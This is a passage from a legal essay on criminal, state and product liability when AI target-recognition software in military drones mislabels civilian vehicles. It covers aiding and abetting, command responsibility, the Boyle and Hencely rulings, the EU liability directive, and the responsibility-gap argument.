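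Other courts have used a lower standard. In applying Additional Protocol I, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted recklessness about whether the people attacked were civilians, and a Bosnian court followed that approach in 2009. A national court that did the same could convict the engineer who wrote the memo and delivered the model without a warning.

Negligence is not enough under either standard, so an engineer who failed to consider farm lorries, however carelessly, is not a war criminal. Crootof (2016) warns in *War Torts* that an autonomous weapon could destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one would be criminally liable.

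The ICC can also prosecute disproportionate attacks in international armed conflicts, even if the accused didn't intend to hit civilians. But the accused must have known that the attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If the developer of a program that undercounts bystanders can't see the operation, they will hardly ever know what advantage the commander expected from it.

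### Code written before the war

The Rome Statute covers conduct that took place "in the context of and was associated with" an armed conflict. Gaeta argues that this requirement normally excludes programmers, who usually work in peacetime with no particular conflict in mind. Bo replies that programmers may write or upgrade software during a conflict, and that their control over the software continues while it is in use.

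Gaeta's objection is persuasive for a company that sold a general vehicle recogniser to several armies before any of them was at war. It is much weaker for the Ukrainian companies that retrain their models on new footage so that drones can find Russian vehicles in the current war. The more often developers update military software, the more of their work they do during a conflict and because of it.

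The timing also matters less if the developer is accused of helping someone else commit a crime. The attack itself then provides the link to the conflict, and a person can help in advance and from far away.

Another possible route is to read the duty to review new weapons in Article 36 as binding on the individuals who develop and acquire them, so that a serious breach could be a crime. Gaeta presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Article 36 is addressed to states, and the Rome Statute doesn't list failure to review a weapon as a war crime. Even if courts accepted the idea, it might apply more naturally to the officials who approve a weapon than to the engineers who train its software.

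### Helping someone else to commit the crime

Aiding and abetting seems the obvious charge against a supplier. According to Winter, McFarland assumes that it would apply to software developers much as it did to the suppliers of Zyklon B, the gas the Nazis used for mass murder. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, the owner of one supplier, and his deputy, both of whom knew what the gas was for. It acquitted their technician, Joachim Drosihn, after its legal adviser said that knowledge alone couldn't make him guilty if he had no power over the supply. A junior programmer who knows of a fault but can't stop delivery could make the same defence.

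Winter doubts that the comparison helps prosecutors. He cites the ICTY's statement in the Tadić case that a helper's acts must be "specifically directed" towards a particular crime, which a developer's almost never are. The ICTY's appeals judges abandoned that requirement in 2014, so this objection is much weaker outside the ICC. At the ICC, prosecutors must prove that the developer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A company that sells a recogniser to make money may know that the buyer is careless without wanting anyone to attack a farmer.

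The case of the farm lorry raises a more basic difficulty, because a person can be an accomplice only if somebody commits the crime. If the crew honestly believed that they were attacking an army truck, they lacked the intent that the war crime requires, so the developer had no crime to aid. Aiding and abetting therefore fits a developer who keeps supporting an army that deliberately attacks civilians much better than one whose faulty software misleads an honest crew.

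Winter's own solution is joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the ICTY developed for people who share a criminal plan. In its widest form, participants in the plan are also liable for foreseeable crimes that go beyond it. He argues that the doctrine could apply to software developers in certain contexts. But it requires a common criminal purpose, and a contract to supply target-recognition software isn't evidence of one.

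### Treating the developer as a commander

Some lawyers would use command responsibility instead. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as their commanders. Seixas Nunes argues that a programmer who designs the algorithm for a mission can be a commander in fact.

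This would make convictions much easier. A military commander is liable under Article 28 if he or she "should have known" of the crimes, a standard close to negligence. A developer who could not be convicted under Article 30 for ignoring a risk could then be convicted for failing to notice it.

But the proposal doesn't fit Article 28 well. The article covers crimes that a commander's forces commit, and software can't commit a crime because it can't have the required intent. The commander must also have effective control, which ICC judges have described as the material power to prevent or punish crimes or to refer them to the authorities. Anthropic had no such power over Claude on the Pentagon's networks, and the developer of a recogniser can't give orders to a drone crew. Seixas Nunes's version works best for a programmer inside the armed force who prepares a weapon for a particular mission.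 It is little help in judging a company that delivered a general-purpose model a year earlier.

### Does monitoring create a duty to act?

A developer may do nothing wrong before handover and then learn of a fault in the software from records of its use. The charge would then be failure to act. Bo accepts that programmers can cause harm by omission if they have a legal duty to prevent it. But Seixas Nunes notes that it is unsettled whether a person can commit a war crime by omission, apart from special rules such as the one on commanders.

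Knowing about a fault doesn't by itself create a legal duty to act. A journalist who discovers that a recogniser mislabels farm lorries has no duty under criminal law to tell the army. A developer's duty might come from a maintenance contract that promises warnings of serious faults. Many national legal systems also impose a duty on people who have created a danger, and that duty could apply to whoever trained and delivered the model. No rule of international law clearly requires a developer who monitors military software to correct it.

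These rules give developers a reason not to monitor their software after handover. If a company refuses the army's records, its engineers are unlikely to have the knowledge that Article 30 requires. If it accepts them and an engineer finds the wrong labels, a prosecutor has evidence of what the engineer knew and when. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against monitoring, even though it is one of the best ways to find the fault before somebody dies.

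The danger to the company is smaller than that advice suggests. Knowledge gained from monitoring is incriminating mainly if the company does nothing about it. Promptly warning the army would usually fulfil any duty to act and would be strong evidence that the developer didn't accept the risk. Refusing to monitor also carries some risk, because the engineers may already know about the fault from tests before delivery, and some national courts treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as if they knew.

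Still, a company that monitors its software has to keep responding to what it finds, and each warning might ground its customer's drones. It would have less reason to stay ignorant if the contract required it to examine the records it can get and report serious faults by a fixed deadline. Monitoring would then be part of its engineers' job, and they would know what to do when they found a serious fault. This doesn't apply to a developer that can't access the network its software runs on, because that developer hasn't chosen to be ignorant.

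The duty also has to fall on a particular person. The engineer who finds the fault may report it to a manager, who decides not to tell the army. The engineer has probably then done everything in their power, and any case would be against the manager.

### One strike, four versions

The table shows how strong the case against the original developer would be under four possible histories of the strike on the farm lorry. In each, the crew honestly believe the label.

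| What happened | Act | Causation | State of mind | Link to the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knew of the fault at delivery and hid it | Disputed | Met | Recklessness met; ICC standard doubtful | Met if delivered for this war |
| The model learned the behaviour in use, without the developer's access | Disputed | Disputed | Not met, unless the developer foresaw this kind of error and accepted it | Disputed if the work ended in peacetime |
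| The developer saw the fault in monitoring and did nothing | Disputed, because it is an omission | Met if a warning would have prevented the strike | Recklessness met; ICC standard doubtful | Met |
| The military retrained the model | Not met | Probably broken | Not met | Disputed |

In a hypothetical case, a developer's tests show that a model that labels vehicles for drone crews mislabels 4 per cent of civilian vehicles, mostly covered lorries. The head of the project removes this result from the test report and delivers the model to an army at war. Causation is easy to prove if the army would have kept its drones away from farmland had it known about the errors. Because the project head didn't attack anyone himself, the prosecutor has to argue that he committed the crime through an innocent crew. A court that accepts recklessness might convict him, but the ICC probably wouldn't unless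 he knew that crews would act on the labels without checking them.

If the developer had reported the result honestly, there would be almost no case against him, because the army would have decided to fly over farmland knowing how the model handled farm lorries. Attention would then turn to the commander.

A model may pass its tests with an error rate of 1 per cent, then change its behaviour as it learns at the front, where the developer can't see it. If the engineers had no reason to expect this, they lack the state of mind required for any war crime. If they wrote a memo warning of it, ignored the memo and left the learning switched on, a prosecutor could argue that they accepted the risk. The engineers would answer that the army could have frozen the model, but that holds only if they had given the army a way to do so and explained why it mattered.

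**A known fault left uncorrected.** An engineer studying the army's records in June finds that the model is mislabelling farm lorries. Her manager decides to say nothing until the contract comes up for renewal, and the strike happens ten days later. The manager knows more than the developer in any other version of the case, and he makes his decision during the war. But he has only failed to act, so the prosecutor must show that he had a legal duty to do so.

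Causation then depends on what the engineer should have done. If retraining and approval take 21 days, a new version would have come too late to save the driver, so the failure to retrain did not cause the death. The failure to warn did, because a telephone call could have grounded the drones within a day. If the strike had come an hour after the engineer's discovery, however, even a warning might not have prevented it.

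The army's own engineers might retrain the model on images from a front without civilians, raising its error rate from 1 per cent to 4. The original developer's work would still be a cause in the loosest sense, since without it there would have been no model to retrain. But the army would have changed the part of the system that failed, and the developer would have known nothing about the change. The developer would therefore lack the state of mind required for guilt, which alone would defeat a case against it.

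The army's engineer is now the developer of the version that failed. She works during the war and for its purposes, so the link to the conflict is clear. If she compared the versions, saw the jump in errors and installed the new one anyway, she is in much the same position as the project head who hid his test results. Her commanding officer has effective control over her, which an army does not have over a company's staff, but the officer would be liable under Article 28 only if she had committed a crime.

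### Prosecutions so far

No developer appears to have been prosecuted for a war crime committed after handover. Neither Bo nor Seixas Nunes cites such a case, and they argue instead from other kinds of crime and from general principles. The closest comparisons suggest that prosecutors turn first to the person using the machine.

In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Accident investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Bo recounts that prosecutors charged the driver, while the criminal investigation of Uber ended in March 2019. Gaeta describes the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car was on Autopilot when it killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019. Tesla sold Autopilot as an aid for a driver who stays alert, and the maker of a military recogniser might similarly point out that crews are supposed to check its labels.

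In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff had mistaken it for a military target. According to Seixas Nunes, the ICTY prosecutor's review committee blamed inadequate databases. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers, but the ICTY prosecutor opened no criminal investigation.

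## Who else can be held responsible, and is there a gap?

No court convicted anyone for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but in 1999 the United States agreed to pay China $4.5 million for the people killed and injured and $28 million for the building. It called the payment for the victims voluntary. International law can also require a state to pay for an attack when nobody in its armed forces has committed a crime.

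### The state

The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in articles it adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but according to Bo and colleagues, lawyers widely regard them as customary law that applies to every state. A claim must show that the conduct breached the state's international obligations and can be attributed to the state. Attribution is usually straightforward for a strike, because Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Those members include the drone crew, the army engineer who retrained the recogniser and the officer who sent out the new version.

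A state can breach the laws of war even if no individual is guilty. Suppose the army's engineer reports that the retrained recogniser mislabels 4 per cent of civilian vehicles. The test office files the report, assuming that headquarters has a copy. Headquarters tells the units about the new version but not about the errors. The crew check each label as their orders require and still hit a farm lorry. Each person may have a reasonable excuse, but the army as a whole had information that could have saved the driver, so another state could argue that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

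The claim also doesn't depend on identifying which component failed. A state that brought a claim over the strike on the school in Minab would have to show that American forces carried out the attack and breached a rule, such as the duty to verify targets. It would not have to prove whether AI or the ageing target database was at fault.

But a state isn't responsible for every bad outcome. If the crew, the engineers and headquarters all took reasonable care, and the recogniser made a mistake that nobody could have expected, there may have been no breach. In that case the state owes the driver's family nothing under these rules.

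States also have duties that begin long before an attack. They must provide their forces with legal advisers, train them in the law, repress serious violations and, if they are parties to the Protocol, review new weapons. Bo and colleagues point out that such duties also apply in peacetime. The Geneva Conventions add a general duty to "ensure respect" for their rules, which several authorities interpret as a duty of due diligence, or reasonable care.

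Lawyers disagree about what due diligence requires, but for software that keeps changing, it should include practical steps. During development, the state can insist on training images that include civilian traffic. It can test each version for errors that endanger civilians and tell units what has changed. It can also update its training courses and brief its legal advisers on each new version, since an adviser last briefed on an older version can't give a commander sound advice about the current one. Once the software is in use, the state can act on warnings.

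No treaty sets an acceptable error rate for weapons. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and whether human performance is the right comparison. They think the answer depends on the circumstances and on how similar weapons perform. An error rate that is tolerable against warships on the open sea could be unacceptable on a road where most vehicles are civilian.

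Even a good claim may never be heard. A state can bring one if the breach injured it, and other states can do so if the attacker owed the obligation to the whole international community. The driver's family usually can't bring an international claim themselves, so they depend on a government that may not want a dispute with the attacker. If a drone from the driver's own country killed him, no foreign state has been injured. The family may also be unable to sue in national courts. The United States lets people sue the federal government for many injuries, but not for those arising from its forces' combatant activities in wartime.

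### What a commander or operator must know

International humanitarian law doesn't list what a commander must know about software. Bo and colleagues treat it as an open question how much technical knowledge the law requires of people who plan attacks. In a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the ICTY asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

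A commander who uses the truck recogniser should know which version is running and at what threshold, what has changed since his unit trained on it, how often it mislabels civilian vehicles in similar surroundings, and how to stop it. He doesn't need to understand its parameters. An operator needs to know which labels to distrust and how to check them. This knowledge matters more with an autonomous weapon, because the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. A commander who can't examine each target in advance has to rely on what he knows about the system.

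An unannounced change can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose technicians install the retrained recogniser without telling the commander, whose unit's briefing sheet still describes the old version. About one in twenty of the old version's "military" labels was wrong. The retrained version mislabels 4 per cent of civilian vehicles. If it finds the same 95 military vehicles a day but also mislabels 20 civilian ones, about one in six of its "military" labels is wrong. A commander who thought one check per label was enough for the old version might want two for the new one if he knew about the change.

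This commander has not been careless if he had no reason to expect the change. The officer who released the version without a warning bears more responsibility. The commander is more responsible if the warning arrived and he didn't read it. He is also more responsible if he knows that technicians often install new versions without telling him. He may not know the new error rate, but he knows that his briefing sheet may be out of date, and he can ask for the version number before a mission.

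If the software learns in use, nobody can accurately notify the commander of each change. But he can know that it is learning, what limits its designers have set and when somebody last tested it. If he sends it to a road with heavy civilian traffic without knowing any of this, he is responsible for taking that risk, even though he couldn't have predicted the particular mistake.

Even if a commander's carelessness isn't a war crime, armed forces can punish it under their own law. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence.

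An operator may know about a weakness but have no time to act on it. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that once a weapon acts too fast for people to supervise it effectively, prosecutors may find it impossible to prove the required state of mind. He recommends designing autonomous weapons for teamwork between people and machines, which should reduce crime and make it easier to hold people responsible. For the recogniser, this might mean a screen that shows the current software version and marks the vehicle types on which its performance has changed, with enough time for the operator to reject a label.

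### Suing the company in the United States

The driver's family could try to sue the company that trained the recogniser. In the United States, people generally sue for injuries under state law, but federal law sometimes overrides such claims against military suppliers.

The main precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in training, and his father sued the manufacturer. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. Since nobody could sue the government for choosing that design, the Court reasoned, a claim against the company for following it could conflict with federal interests. The resulting government-contractor defence protects a company if three conditions hold:

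- The government approved precise specifications for the equipment.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The company warned the government about the dangers they involved.

The defence is less useful to a company that makes its own design choices. *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer can deliver that capacity and still include a safety feature that state law requires. A contract for a recogniser might similarly require it to find 90 per cent of military trucks without specifying the training images. If the company then left covered farm lorries out of those images, it would have a weak defence.

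The developer's defence would be stronger if the government had approved the selection of images after reading a warning about farm lorries. A company that removed the bad results from its test report would have given no such warning. The defence generally doesn't cover stock models, so a developer that sells the army the same model it sells to other customers may not be able to use it. Each new version also raises the question of what the government approved and whether the company delivered it.

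Some federal appeals courts had given contractors broader protection in war zones. They held that the combatant-activities exception, which bars suits against the government over combat in wartime, also reflected a federal policy against suing contractors who worked under military command in combat.

In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this broader protection by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by one of Fluor's subcontractors had built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and used it there to kill 5 people and wound 17. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had not supervised him as its contract and the base rules required. Winston Hencely, a soldier whom the explosion permanently disabled, sued the company. The Court held that federal law didn't block his claim, because the military had neither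 ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

Older accounts of a blanket ban on such suits are therefore out of date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the ruling also displaces the tests other appeals courts had used. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) explains that plaintiffs can now proceed by showing that the company departed from what the government wanted. This would be easy to show if the contract required the recogniser's developer to report errors on civilian vehicles and the developer hid them. If the army lowered the threshold itself, the developer could say that the army had made the decision.

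The ruling allows Hencely's case to continue but doesn't award him damages, and a suit over the farm lorry would be harder. A military crew chose to attack the lorry, so the company would blame them and might argue that courts shouldn't judge battlefield decisions. The family would also need military records that the government might withhold as secret. The dissenting judges warned that even Hencely's suit could expose sensitive documents and take service members away from their duties. Congress could restore broader protection by statute, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons testing.

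### Liability for updates in Europe

European law may make it easier to sue a developer over software that changes after handover. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), manufacturers must pay for deaths and injuries that their defective products cause, even if they took all reasonable care. The directive covers software, including software in the cloud according to its preamble, which also counts AI developers as manufacturers.

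A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within its control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or can supply updates itself or through someone else.

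This definition is much broader than the power to see or stop a system in service. Anthropic can't access Claude on the Pentagon's networks, but it can train new versions and supply them through its partners. A company with a similar arrangement in Europe might therefore have control under the directive. If it had supplied a correction that the army never installed, it could reasonably argue that it was no longer responsible for the missing update.

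The rule on missing updates would also help the family if a manager learned about the farm lorries and said nothing. Unlike a prosecutor, they wouldn't have to prove the manager's state of mind, because they could rely on the company's failure to supply a necessary update.

When a court decides whether the product is defective, it must take into account any ability of the model to learn in use. If the army retrains the model, liability may depend on the licence, because the directive's definition of control includes authorising or consenting to modifications by others. A company that gives the army the right to retrain its model may therefore remain liable for the result, which will give company lawyers another reason to refuse the modification rights that armed forces want.

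If the company didn't consent to the modification and can't supply updates, it has a good argument that the army caused the defect. The army may not be liable as a manufacturer either. Someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer only if they then place it on the market or put it into service, which the directive defines as commercial activities. An army that retrains a recogniser for its own drones probably isn't engaged in commercial activity.

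Unlike the EU AI Act, the directive doesn't exclude military products. Its listed exclusions are for nuclear accidents covered by international conventions and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive therefore seems to cover a company that sells a recogniser to a European army. But it applies to products supplied or first used on the EU market, so it may not cover a recogniser exported directly to a country outside the EU. If the strike happens abroad, the court may also have to apply another country's law.

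Courts will also have to decide when a weapon is defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, a test that is hard to apply to something designed to destroy vehicles. A court could reasonably find that a civilian driver is entitled to expect a recogniser not to confuse farm lorries with army trucks unusually often. It might also find that no recogniser is perfect and that the crew should have checked.

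The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The recogniser that the company delivered in March stays under the 1985 directive, unless a court treats a later, substantially changed version as a new product. The family could claim for the driver's death, but not for the lorry if he used it only for work. The company couldn't use a clause in its contract with the army to limit what it owes the family.

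The directive could also encourage companies to give up control. A developer that stops supplying updates after delivery remains liable for defects that existed at handover but faces less risk of claims over later problems. The army would then lose the help of the engineers who know the model best. It can prevent this by requiring updates in the contract, but it may have to pay more for them because they add to the developer's liability.

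### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias called the problem a "responsibility gap" in his 2004 paper on learning machines. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes how it works, and an operator who follows the instructions can control it, but at some point neither can predict what a learning machine will do. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

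The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this kind of argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He then considered who that could be when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the army about this risk, and they can't predict every choice of a system designed to choose for itself. The commander ordered the weapon into use but didn't choose that target. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

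Sparrow had in mind weapons far more independent than a recogniser that engineers retrain at base. His argument is much weaker for the documented systems, because people choose the new data, test the result and install it.

One reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable weapon. A person who releases a dangerous dog in a playground can't escape blame by saying the dog chose which child to bite. This reply also works for a weapon that learns in use, if the commander knew it was learning and had an alternative. It doesn't work if someone replaced the software without telling the commander, who had agreed to use a different version. Responsibility then shifts towards whoever made or released the change.

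Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. The engineer may have left farm lorries out of the training images, the tester may have looked only at overall accuracy, and the crew may have accepted the label too quickly. Each can deserve some blame even if none of them could have caused the strike alone. This reply works well when the software changes through retraining, because people are involved in each change. When the change comes from learning in use or from drift, responsibility falls mainly on the people who allowed the learning or should have monitored performance.

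Courts can't add several people's small mistakes together to make one war crime, because each defendant must meet the conditions for guilt. Saxon accepts that fairness limits criminal law and argues that courts shouldn't stretch those limits in ways that violate the dignity of the accused. He would also rely on state responsibility.

The state could also pay for the harm even if it broke no rule. In a second article, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposed making states pay for acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, whether or not the acts are lawful. This reply is strongest when software changes, because the family would only have to show that the state's attack caused the harm, not who changed the software or whether anyone could have predicted the mistake.

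States have not accepted such a rule, and it wouldn't fully meet Sparrow's objection, because he wanted a person to be answerable for the death and a payment from the treasury doesn't provide that. The payment would still help the family and give the state a financial reason to find the fault before the next attack.

### When the law is clear but the evidence is missing

If everybody took reasonable care and nobody could have expected the mistake, existing law may hold no one responsible. This is a gap in the law, and it would remain even if investigators had a complete record of what happened. If an officer instead knew about the errors and released the new version anyway, the law may already make somebody responsible, and the case would fail for lack of proof only if the record of this were missing.

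Suppose 120 of the army's 200 drones carry the retrained version, which mislabels 4 per cent of civilian vehicles, and 80 still carry the old one, which mislabels 1 per cent. A drone hits a farm lorry and destroys its own memory. Nobody recorded which version it carried. If all the drones see similar traffic, the chance that a wrong label came from the new version is

(120 × 0.04) / (120 × 0.04 + 80 × 0.01) = 4.8 / 5.6

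or about 86 per cent. But the old version might have made the same mistake. If the new version repeats all the old one's mistakes and adds three more for each of them, the chance that the retraining caused this one is 3.6 / 5.6, or about 64 per cent.

A civil court that asks what is more likely than not might accept this, although judges are often reluctant to rely on statistics alone. A criminal court couldn't convict the engineer when there was a 36 per cent chance that her work made no difference. If the army had kept the image, the version number and copies of both models with their settings, an investigator could run the image through both and see whether the old version makes the same mistake.

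Other missing records can protect other people:

| Missing record | What investigators may be unable to show | Who may escape responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for the version | What the developer and the army knew about its errors | The person who released it |
| Notice of the change | Whether the unit received a warning | The commander, or the office that should have sent it |
| Image, label and operator's response | Whether the crew had reason to doubt the label | The crew |

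Bo and colleagues expect opaque AI to make investigations harder but think digital logs could make them easier. They recommend that states identify technical features that affect whether investigators can trace a violation to a person. Learning that overwrites the old parameters without saving a copy is an obvious candidate. A state that fields a weapon that learns this way will struggle to investigate its own attacks, which arguably conflicts with its duty to repress serious violations.

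A claim against the state needs fewer of these records, because the state is responsible whichever member of its forces made the mistake. The claimant still has to prove a breach, and the attacking state holds most of the evidence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed a claimant state to rely more on indirect evidence when the other state had exclusive control of the territory. The same reasoning could apply when a state controls the only logs, but the Court also required that such evidence leave no room for reasonable doubt.

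The European Union's directive is more generous to claimants. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. That may not help the driver's family if the army holds the logs, because the company can truthfully say it has nothing to disclose. But if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the family can show that a defect probably existed and probably caused the death, the court must presume both. The company can then try to prove otherwise, but it may also need the army's records to do so.
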